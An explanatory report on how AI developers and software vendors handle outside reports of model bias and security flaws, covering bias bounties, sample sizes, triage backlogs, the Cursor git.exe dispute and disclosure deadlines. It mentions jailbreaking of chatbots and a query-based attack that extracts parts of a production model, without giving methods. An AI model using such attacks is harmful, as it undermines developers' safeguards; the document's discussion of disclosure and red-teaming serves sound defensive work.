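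That doesn't seem to be the case. Google appeared in 23% of the discrimination incidents, more than any other company, and it sends complaints about content to its feedback function. OpenAI appeared most often in the misinformation incidents, and it excludes hallucinations from its bounty. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, though they don't argue that companies should pay for such reports.

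When Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI in 2023, it named "unfair bias" among the concerns that the technology raised, according to TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program*. A few smaller companies have gone further. The travel company Skyscanner gives testers an example query for what it calls "AI Bias Testing," which is more practical help with bias than the main bounty pages of OpenAI or Anthropic offer.

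The résumé investigator can still write to a developer through OpenAI's form, Google's feedback function, or Anthropic's email address for safety issues and similar concerns. These channels all accept a complaint about a single bad answer, but none is an obvious place to send a spreadsheet of thousands of answers that each look fine when read alone. Even if the petition for a copyright exemption for bias research had succeeded, it would not have helped here, because it concerned the right to run the test, not anyone's duty to read the results.

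### Earlier audits and bias bounties

Companies have responded to outside evidence of bias before. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii to guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers gave the companies their results before publication, much as a security researcher would.

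Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, well above the rates of the three companies that had faced the publicity.

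This is encouraging evidence, though not proof, that a public audit can get a bias fixed. The first audit didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The task was also unusually easy to audit, because each program was tested on a fixed set of photographs with accepted answers. Résumé ratings would be harder to audit, because they have no accepted answers and a company could dispute the investigator's choice of résumés as well as the result.

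Twitter tried paying for such findings in 2021. Users had complained the year before that its photo-cropping tool was racially biased. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the company ran its own analysis, partly withdrew the tool, and then held what they call the first AI bias bounty. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Twitter gave contestants the model and its code, and they had one week to find a harm that the company's analysis had missed. Entries had to include a written explanation and the code and data needed to reproduce the result.

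Four judges scored the entries. Unintentional harms earned more points than those that required a doctored image, and entries also scored higher the more severe the harm was, the more people it affected, and the more clearly it was demonstrated. First prize was $3,500 out of a total pool of $7,000. Contestants could publish their findings afterward without the company's approval.

The format solved several of the problems that Google and OpenAI describe. The judges compared all the entries together, so Twitter didn't need to pay the first person to report each bias. Contestants ran the model themselves and supplied their code, so the judges could reproduce the results. The prize was for finding a bias, so it didn't matter that no single line of code would fix it.

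But Twitter took little risk in choosing this tool. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, pointed out that the tool's failings were already public and that the company had partly retired it. The group also criticized Twitter for keeping the winners' scores secret and for giving more points to harms that affect more people, which discourages contestants from looking for bias against small groups such as transgender people. Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty.

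Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programs launched between 2021 and 2024, all by American organizations. Two nonprofits, Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence, mainly gave contestants data to work with instead of a company's live product. The bounty platform Bugcrowd offered private bias contests to its customers. The US Defense Department's 2024 contest, which offered $24,000 for finding bias in an open-source language model, came closest to testing a modern chatbot. Only people in the United States could enter, and they could question the model but got no special access to its workings.

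None of the five was a public contest run by a leading AI developer on its own generative model. The list may be incomplete, because a single researcher searched in English and stopped in November 2024. Bugcrowd's customers could also have held unpublicized contests. The largest prize pool among the five was less than half of the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a single universal jailbreak on biological dangers.

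Researchers have continued to look for bias without waiting for the companies. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024) analyzes crowdsourced attempts to draw biased content from generative AI, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) extends crowd auditing to agents. This work can show that a model is biased, but getting the developer to confirm the bias is harder, partly because of the arithmetic involved.

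### How many queries it takes to show a bias

Suppose a model reads résumés and outputs only "yes" or "no" on whether to interview the applicant. It outputs "yes" for 50% of the résumés with men's names and 45% of otherwise similar résumés with women's names. If employers used it on 100,000 women, about 5,000 would miss an interview they would have got with a man's name.

A single demonstration is almost useless as evidence of this bias. If the investigator submits one résumé under each name and the two answers are independent, only the man gets an interview 27.5% of the time, only the woman does 22.5% of the time, and both get the same answer in the other half of cases. A rule that a flaw must appear in at least half of all attempts would exclude this bias, however many people it affected.

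The investigator therefore has to compare rates over many answers. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. In the standard formula, these two choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The rest depends on how much the answers vary and on the size of the gap:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

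The investigator needs about 1,560 queries for each group, or 3,120 in total. The earlier example needed only 400 per group because the model gave a numerical score, which carries more information than a yes or no. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. The last column below assumes an invented limit of 100 queries a day:

| Share of men and women who get an interview | Queries per group | Total queries | Days needed |
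|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 770 | 8 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 3,120 | 32 |
| 50% and 47.5% | 6,270 | 12,540 | 126 |

Submitting each résumé under both kinds of name and comparing the paired answers can reduce these numbers, but testing many occupations increases them. If there were no real bias, about two of forty separate tests would still show a gap by chance. A common correction for this raises the requirement to about 3,300 queries per group, or 264,000 for all forty occupations.

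A paying API customer can easily send 3,120 short requests. But the public chatbot can answer differently because the company gives it other instructions, and OpenAI bans automated collection there, which makes a test of this size impractical. Anthropic tells bounty testers to avoid tools that generate substantial traffic. That is sensible advice for testing a server's security, but it would worry an investigator who needs to send many requests. The company may also update the model partway through a month-long test.

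The company has the same sample-size problem when it checks the report. An analyst who runs 200 queries per group, thinking that is plenty, has only about a 17% chance of detecting the five-point gap, and could in good faith close a correct report as impossible to reproduce. To avoid this, the investigator has to send the exact prompts, all the answers, the dates and the settings, and the analyst needs time to use them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and from which location. Most of the reporting systems in their survey have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

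## What happens to reports when too few people handle them?

The résumé investigator's spreadsheet would take an analyst days to check properly, and it arrives among duplicates, vague complaints and urgent reports of exposed data. If the company has too few people for this work, a good report can stall at any point between arrival and reply. The investigator usually can't tell where, because a lost email, a hasty rejection and a deliberate refusal can all look the same from outside.

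### Where a report gets stuck

A person or a program first logs the report and opens a case, a step called intake. A company with few staff has good reason to automate intake, but it may then have nobody watching when the automation fails. The code-editor company Cursor took a month to tell one firm that its automated intake had failed to process the firm's report.

The database maker Turso closed its bug bounty in May 2026, complaining that a worthless report takes its sender perhaps a minute but takes Turso's staff hours to read, understand and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* Triage takes judgment, but an analyst under that kind of pressure will be tempted to go by a report's title. A report titled "Gap in résumé scores" sounds like a complaint about content, so the analyst could close it as out of scope in thirty seconds.

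The analyst then has to send a valid report to a team that can fix the flaw. The billing bug obviously belongs to the developers of the invoice page. The résumé bias probably belongs to the people who train the model, who may have no queue for outside reports. An analyst without time to find the right team may send the bias report to a product team that can't fix it.

Understaffing harms a bias report most when someone tries to reproduce it, because a hurried analyst will probably run too few queries to see the gap. Even conventional flaws take a lot of checking. Anthropic uses its models to look for security holes in open-source software and pays six outside firms to review the results, but human review is still the slowest part of the process, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

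Engineers have to fix reported flaws alongside their other work. As of May 2026, the maintainers of open-source projects, who look after the code and are often volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

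Replying to the person who sent a report takes the least work of any step and is the easiest to skip, because nothing goes wrong inside the company when an analyst forgets to write back. Forgetting to fix a hole is riskier, since an attacker may use it.

### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

Suppose a team can clear 40 reports a day and receives 60. The backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 600 after 30 working days. If the team reads reports in the order they arrive, a new report then waits 15 working days before anyone opens it.

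Hiring enough people to match the 60 daily arrivals stops the growth but leaves the 600 old reports in place. The next table shows what happens over another 30 working days, depending on how many reports the team can clear:

| Reports cleared per day | Backlog after 30 more days | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 30 days |
| 60 | 600 | 10 days |
| 80 | 0 | Less than a day |

The company has to double the team's output to clear a backlog caused by a one-third shortfall. It could shrink the team again afterward, but few companies hire analysts for only six weeks.

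Most teams rank reports by severity rather than reading them in order. This is sensible, but it makes lower-ranked reports wait. If 40 of each day's 60 reports rank above the résumé bias report, the team spends every day on those 40 and never reaches it. The company's statistics could still show a short average wait for serious flaws.

### Different reasons for the same silence

Suppose the résumé investigator writes to three companies and none of them replies. One hasn't opened the report because hundreds of others are ahead of it. At another, an analyst opened it within the hour, mistook it for a complaint about a single bad answer and filed it with product feedback. The third understood the report and decided that the gap was too small to justify retraining the model, but told nobody outside the company.

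Hiring more staff would help the company that left its mail unopened. The company that misfiled the report needs better categories, or analysts who can recognize evidence of bias. The company that decided against a fix has already reviewed the report and only needs to send a short refusal with a reason, which the investigator could then dispute.

A company that leaves one report unanswered but handles others promptly probably isn't short of staff across the board, though it may be short of people for one kind of flaw. If a fix appears without any reply, that suggests somebody read the report or somebody else found the same flaw.

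Companies seldom disclose how many people handle reports, though that number would be better evidence of understaffing than delays are. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI gave a figure when responding to the complaints described below. Any claim that they had too few people therefore rests mostly on delays, which can also have other causes.

### Seven months of waiting at Cursor

Mindgard, the security firm that jailbroke Grok, found a flaw in the Windows version of Cursor's code editor on December 15, 2025. When a developer opened a project, Cursor searched multiple places for Git, a common program for tracking changes to code, including the project's own folder. An attacker could publish a project containing a malicious program named git.exe, and Cursor would run it as soon as a developer opened the folder. Mindgard demonstrated this with a copy of Windows Calculator renamed git.exe, and new Calculator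 windows kept opening.

The flaw didn't involve the AI model and anyone could reproduce it in a minute, so it should have been about as easy to handle as the billing bug.

By Mindgard's account in *Cursor 0day*, the firm wrote the same day to the address in Cursor's security.txt file, got no confirmation, wrote again, and asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact. Cursor's chief information security officer eventually replied that an automated process had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty program on HackerOne. This first real answer took a month, although Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days (The Hacker News, *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution*, 2026).

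Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, which closed it the next day as "informative" (interesting, but requiring no action) and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the case, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on January 20 that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and got no reply. On July 14, 2026, it published the full details of the flaw.

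Cursor answered publicly the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company said it had reviewed the report and found it out of scope, because customers choose which projects to open and its bounty generally doesn't cover attacks that depend on a malicious project. It called the risk limited, since the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with that exact name. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders with fewer privileges. But it admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and took responsibility for the delay.

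Mindgard sells AI security testing and gained publicity from the dispute, so its account needs checking. The important parts hold up because Cursor conceded its silence, though it disputed the flaw's severity. Mindgard's claim that the flaw was still there in July is weaker, because its founder told The Hacker News that the newest version it had tested was from April.

It is still unclear when Cursor fixed the flaw. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the company had patched it shortly before Mindgard published. Some outlets quoted a spokesperson as saying that Cursor had addressed it on July 13, while It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes the spokesperson as saying only "we are addressing this." Cursor's statement of July 15 did not mention a fix. In August the company added that the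 editor no longer runs a planted git.exe, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

The poor communication also wasted customers' time. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, one customer said its security team had suspended use of the editor because it could find no official announcement of a fix. The team's own tests suggested that the flaw was gone, but it had only press reports to show the people who had to approve the software. Cursor's staff called the criticism fair and promised to work on how they announce fixes.

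This case is probably weaker evidence of understaffing than it first appears. Cursor was handling other people's reports in the meantime, and on February 13 it published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, found by the firm Novee. Three days later it ignored Mindgard's request for news. Cursor says it had also reached a decision on Mindgard's report. A failed automation, a disputed classification and an unannounced refusal explain most of the seven months, and Cursor never blamed a lack of staff. It could have sent the refusal in January in a few sentences.

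Classifying the flaw was difficult, however. The security firm Cymulate had found the same kind of flaw in several AI coding tools, and The Hacker News compared the companies' responses as of June. GitHub paid a bounty and then downgraded the report to low severity. Google agreed that the flaw was valid but had released no patch. OpenAI closed the report it received as not applicable, reasoning that anyone able to replace git.exe already controls the computer. That reasoning doesn't fit an attack in which the victim downloads the file as part of a project. Cursor closed Cymulate's report after eight days. Mindgard's finding has a score of 8.8 out of 10 in its public CVE record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026).

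Four well-funded companies can't agree on whether a renamed Calculator is a security problem, so they are unlikely to agree on a gap in résumé scores. A closed report doesn't always mean the flaw went unfixed. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another report that Cursor closed as "informative" after fixing the problem in three days.

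### Complaints about OpenAI

The New York Times, in an article that DT Next reprinted, reported that outside researchers had found serious holes in OpenAI's systems and that the company had at first disregarded them. The newspaper acknowledged in the article that it is suing OpenAI. It described two groups whose experiences suggest rather different problems.

In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a bug that exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report stalled in OpenAI's official bounty program. It reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid $500, which Wardle considered low.

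This looks like a failure of triage or routing. OpenAI had engineers who could fix the bug, but the official channel didn't get the report to them. An attacker needed an already compromised device to exploit the bug, so an analyst might reasonably have ranked it below others. But that wouldn't explain why a message to a friend changed its priority. An investigator who knows nobody at OpenAI would presumably still be waiting. In 2024, researchers similarly complained that their applications for access went unanswered.

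The other group, the security company Hacktron, had broken into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July. According to the Times, Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, and later apologized. One of the researchers said, "We just felt like they were angry at us."

Hacktron's own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, is much warmer. They say they first took over OpenAI's public help forum through a flaw in the software that processes uploaded images. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them into the accounts of employees who used the forum. To prove they had this access without reading anything sensitive, they proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. They reported the flaws on a Saturday morning, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. They thank the company for its "attention to detail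 and fast resolution."

So OpenAI quickly fixed the hole, whatever Stuckey thought of the method. The argument was partly about scope, because OpenAI's rules excluded the forum, which another company hosts. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on September 1 and specified that the money was for the flaw on its own side. Hacktron had also written to friends at OpenAI on the day of the report, so its experience doesn't show how fast the official channel works alone.

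OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes all security reports seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised. That fits Hacktron's timeline but is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account. Pusateri also said that OpenAI recognized "a need to move faster." Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security blamed the company's very rapid growth and its focus on beating competitors, which is plausible but is an outsider's opinion.

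### Reports that AI writes

The clearest evidence of overload comes from programs that say AI-written reports have overwhelmed them. A language model can produce a fluent, detailed description of a security hole that doesn't exist. At Turso's estimate of a minute per report, one person could send 480 in an eight-hour day. If each took two hours to check, one analyst would need 120 working days to get through them.

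Several bug bounty programs have closed or stopped taking reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026. In March, HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had run since 2013. MakePlans, a booking-software company, also ended its program, explaining in *Bug bounty* that poor reports had distracted its staff from real security concerns and that many senders ignored follow-up questions. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. Experts suspected the same cause, but Intel didn't confirm it.

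Large, wealthy companies have had the same trouble. Since October 1, 2026, Google has refused new reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and suggested that researchers try its other programs in the meantime. That could send some of the automated submissions to the people who read reports about Google's AI products.

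Apple limited how many open reports each researcher may have and added a 30-day cooling-off period. It told the Financial Times that amateurs using AI were sending many poor reports, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple relies mainly on people to check reports, though it has begun to use AI to sort them.

The limit soon stopped Apple from receiving a report it needed. Bynario, an Italian startup, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario had sent only five reports in 2026 when Apple blocked further submissions. Its chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The estimate is Bynario's own, but Apple took the company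 seriously enough to contact it after the press called.

None of these programs dealt mainly with the behavior of AI models, so they don't show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels for reporting harmful answers have the same problem. Those channels probably do, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write a complaint about a chatbot, and an analyst can't dismiss a false report of bias by looking at a line of code.

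### Real flaws in bulk

AI also finds many real flaws, and a company can't get rid of those by filtering. Partners in Project Glasswing, which gives companies and others access to Anthropic's strongest models for security work, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI expects the number of flaws it finds in other people's software to "increase sharply in the coming months."

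Anthropic publishes figures for its own search of open-source software, which show where the work piles up. These are the totals on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
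| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic is the outside investigator here, and maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of its reports, or 29%. The shortage also affects senders. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more bugs that they haven't yet had the capacity to report.

The security company VulnCheck got a harsher result when it counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists only 217 entries as fixed. Another 4,866 were with the maintainers and 193 had not yet been reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The rest of the 7,349 entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

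Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two counts of fixes differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while only 217 are labeled "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers had therefore patched 12% or 4% of the reported flaws, depending on the count. Both sides have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws.

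VulnCheck also complains that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while the number of fixes rose by only 15. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because most of the new findings were candidates nobody had reported to them, and many of the reports they did receive were only weeks old. Anthropic warns that patches take a long time and lag behind discoveries. Still, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them.

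Anthropic has responded by passing more of the checking to the people who receive the reports. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November, for example, that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, which left nine still to assess. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This spares the maintainers some private correspondence but gives up the secrecy that coordinated disclosure normally provides for those flaws.

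### Hiring people and paying others to check

The backlog example shows that adding staff works if the company hires enough people, but it also matters whom it hires. If it doubles its analysts and leaves the engineering team as it was, valid reports will wait for an engineer instead of an analyst. For reports of bias, the scarce staff are probably people who understand both statistics and how the model learned the pattern, and they could earn more by working on the next model.

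Companies that profit from open-source software can also pay for help with the reports they create. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). That seems fair, since many of the reports come from Anthropic.

A company can add capacity quickly by outsourcing triage to a platform or a security firm, but it still has to act on the reports itself. HackerOne reproduced the flaw Mindgard had reported in Cursor's editor and sent Cursor the details, but it couldn't make Cursor fix the editor or answer its messages.

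Checking reports before sending them seems to help the recipient. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, whereas at most 15 of the 34 reports sent to curl could turn out to be vulnerabilities. VulnCheck links the curl reports to Anthropic's new scanning service, which leaves validation to maintainers. The comparison is rough because curl may not be typical and the standards differ. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as confirmed even if it is a duplicate or a bug that the maintainer won't fix.

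Cornelißen runs a much smaller search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. His project has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own product, and 120 is a small number, but a maintainer would probably rather receive 120 checked findings than 5,000 unchecked ones.

Reports of bias would be harder to outsource than reports of security flaws. A security firm knows how to confirm that one customer can read another's invoice, but it may have no statistician to check a claim of bias, and it would need permission to send the model thousands of queries. The firm also handles only what the client's policy covers, so if the policy doesn't mention bias, its analyst has little choice but to close the report.

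### Letting software read first

An automated filter can reduce the number of reports analysts have to read. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and its filter keeps 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones. The filter passes on 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones, so the analysts read 140 reports instead of 1,000. About one in three of those is valid, compared with one in twenty before. With this filter, the team that was falling behind with 60 reports a day would receive eight or nine.

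The 860 reports that the filter discards include five that describe real flaws, and the company would have trouble noticing them. If an analyst rereads 100 discarded reports chosen at random, there is a better than even chance that none of the five will be among them, and it will look as if the filter missed nothing.

Worse, a filter that keeps 90% of valid reports could still discard every report about bias. Suppose five of the 50 valid reports concern bias and the other 45 concern security holes. A filter trained on old security reports could keep all 45 and discard all five. The company would then be rejecting bias reports automatically, without anyone having decided to exclude them.

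Letting people appeal to a human reviewer would catch some of these mistakes, since someone who has found a real flaw has a reason to object. Mindgard's objection got its report reopened within days. But people won't know to appeal if the company's filter rejects their reports silently.

A simpler test is to demand proof. In April 2026 Google told reporters to send little more than a "reproducer," meaning the steps or code that trigger the flaw. GitHub redefined what it considers a strong report and began rewarding low-risk findings with merchandise instead of money. Daniel Andrew of the security firm Intruder told IT Brew that false reports can't contain a good reproducer, though the rule may shut out some less important kinds of flaw. Reports of bias could easily be among those shut out, because reproducing bias takes a few thousand prompts and a statistical test, not a short script.

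Software is less reliable at repairing flaws. In August researchers at the security company 1Password tested AI-written patches and found that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). The AI did better when it had more background on the program. Engineers who use it will still have to check the patches, so their backlog will shrink less than the analysts'.

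### Caps and deposits

A cap like Apple's takes little work to run and keeps a single prolific sender from overwhelming the team, but it counts reports without regard to quality. It also restrains a firm like Bynario that reports under its own name much more than it restrains people who can open several accounts.

A cap on *open* reports also gets stricter as the company gets slower. With a limit of five open reports, a researcher can send one every three working days if the company takes 15 working days to close each report, but only one every six if it takes 30, however good the reports are. Apple lets researchers ask for a higher limit, but someone has to read those requests. A company could instead raise the limit automatically for anyone whose earlier reports proved valid.

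Requiring a small deposit, refunded if the report is valid, would make careless reporting expensive. With a $20 deposit and a $500 reward, someone who sends machine-written guesses with a 1% chance of being right would lose nearly $15 per report on average and would presumably stop. A careful tester who is right half the time would still gain an average of $240 per report.

The same deposit rule would be hard on the résumé investigator, who can't expect a reward. At best, the investigator would get the $20 back, and would lose it if a hurried analyst closed the report as out of scope. Twenty dollars also means much more to a student in a poor country than to a security firm. A company that wants reports on flaws it doesn't pay for would have to exempt those reports from the deposit or refund anyone who sends reproducible evidence.

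## What can a researcher do when a company does not answer?

A researcher whose report gets no reply can contact other people at the company, bring in an outside body, warn others, publish, or give up. Publication comes late in the list below because nobody can undo it.

| Choice | Cost to users | Cost to the investigator | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try other contacts | Longer exposure | A few hours | Almost none |
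| Go through a bounty platform | Longer exposure | Possible limits on publishing | Platform fees and staff time |
| Ask a coordinator for help | Longer exposure, usually with an end date | Less control over timing | A deadline it didn't choose |
| Warn other affected companies | A greater risk of leaks | Many more messages to write | Competitors learn about its flaw |
| Publish a warning without details | Worry, with little they can act on | A claim that nobody can check | Awkward questions before it has a fix |
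| Publish everything | Exposure to copycats until a fix arrives | Possible legal threats or a lost account | Bad publicity and a rushed repair |
| Stay silent | Exposure to anyone else who finds the flaw | No credit for the work | None, until someone else finds it |

### Finding someone who will answer

If a report was lost, a second email may be enough. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard asks companies to acknowledge a report within seven days. If a company doesn't, Mindgard makes at least three attempts to reach it by different routes, over 30 days or more, before it considers calling in a coordinator. A dated record of these attempts also helps if the company later accuses the investigator of acting rashly.

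A bounty platform can bring a report to the attention of the company's staff, as HackerOne did in the Cursor case. But some bounty programs forbid participants from publishing their findings, and VulnCheck refuses to take part in those.

A researcher can take the report to a coordinator, which can set a publication date. CERT/CC usually publishes 45 days after its first attempt to reach the vendor, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, so the vendor doesn't gain time by not replying. CISA also takes cases, but since November 17, 2026 it has accepted reports only through its new platform, VINCE-NT, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Both organizations deal with security vulnerabilities, so the investigator with the résumés would probably have a harder time getting help than the consultant with the billing bug.

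CERT/CC doesn't object to researchers publishing their own advisory about an unresponsive vendor, but recommends sending the vendor a draft first. This takes little effort, and the vendor may catch a mistake. A draft that gives a publication date also sometimes prompts a reply from a vendor that ignored earlier questions.

### Warning people before publishing

If the same flaw affects several companies' models, another company may be more responsive. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers some of a commercial model's hidden internals by sending it queries. Before publishing, the researchers made sure the affected products had defenses. They also sent advance copies to every company that might be affected, even where they couldn't confirm the attack worked.

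Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, declines by default to share its reports with third parties (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team has seen such arrangements lead to more leaks and slower patches.

Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has been trialing a policy of publishing a warning, without technical details, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. The warning names the company that received the report, the product concerned and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explains that a chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers who use its chips pass it on to customers. With early notice, the phone makers know to start asking for the fix. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers," though he accepts that it will bring unwelcome attention to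 some vendors that have nobody downstream to alert. Bruce Schneier, who had argued for full disclosure in 2007, had mixed feelings about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

A vague warning is less useful for a jailbreak, because most people already assume that any chatbot has jailbreaks. A more specific warning can reveal the method, because the method may be only a sentence long.

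### Comparing the harm from waiting and publishing

Waiting leaves users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. Publishing exposes them to many more people, but usually for a shorter time. An example with invented numbers shows how an investigator might compare the two.

Suppose attackers who exploit the billing bug do $100,000 of harm a week. While the bug is secret, there is a 10% chance in any week that somebody has found it and is using it. The company has ignored the report and won't fix the bug for 40 weeks, so the expected harm from waiting is 10% × 40 × $100,000, or $400,000. If the investigator publishes everything, the company fixes the bug in three weeks, but in each of those weeks there is an 80% chance that attackers are using it. The expected harm is then 80% × 3 × $100,000, or $240,000, so publishing is better.

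It doesn't take much to change the answer:

| What is different | Expected harm from waiting | Expected harm from publishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| The company is working on a fix, due in four weeks | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Attackers are certainly using the bug already | $4,000,000 | $300,000 |
| A fix takes 20 weeks even under pressure | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
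| The bug is hard to exploit, so the chance after publication is only 20% | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Users who know about the bug can avoid half the harm | $400,000 | $120,000 |

The investigator has to guess most of these numbers, and the hardest to guess is the chance that attackers already know about the flaw. Google (2015) gave no figure, but its informed opinion was that when its staff find a vulnerability in a high-profile target, advanced attackers often know about it already, because they invest considerably more in looking.

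Setting a deadline can do less harm than either publishing immediately or waiting indefinitely. Suppose the investigator privately gives the company 12 weeks, and the company fixes the bug in time to avoid publication. The expected harm is then $120,000. If the company misses the deadline and the investigator publishes, the total is $360,000, which is still a little better than waiting indefinitely. With these numbers, a deadline is better than immediate publication if the company is more likely than not to meet it. But if attackers are already using the bug, 12 weeks of secrecy would do $1.2 million of harm, which is why many deadlines are only a few days in that situation.

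The argument for waiting seems much weaker for the résumé bias. No attacker is involved, so secrecy protects nobody. The model marks women down every week whether or not anyone knows, and publishing the finding lets employers stop using it. The best reason to give the company some notice is that its staff might find a mistake in the analysis. That might justify waiting a few weeks, but probably not six months.

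### Does the threat of publication speed up fixes?

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish vulnerabilities, and Google Project Zero describes the results as not "particularly compelling." Vendors took over six months to fix many vulnerabilities and never fixed others. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities it counted from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60, or 3%, without a fix.

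These figures probably overstate what an ordinary investigator could achieve. Companies know Project Zero and expect it to enforce its deadlines. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. If every report had one, a company with too few engineers couldn't prioritize them all.

To isolate the effect of publication, the economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compared how quickly vendors patched public vulnerabilities with how quickly they patched ones only the vendor knew about. In their 2010 paper, disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

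That result depends on statistical adjustment. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, plotted data from the study covering 2001 to 2003, and the raw curves show the opposite, with public vulnerabilities going unpatched for longer. A plausible explanation is that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. The adjusted estimate is more believable than the raw one, but its accuracy depends on how well the study adjusted for severity.

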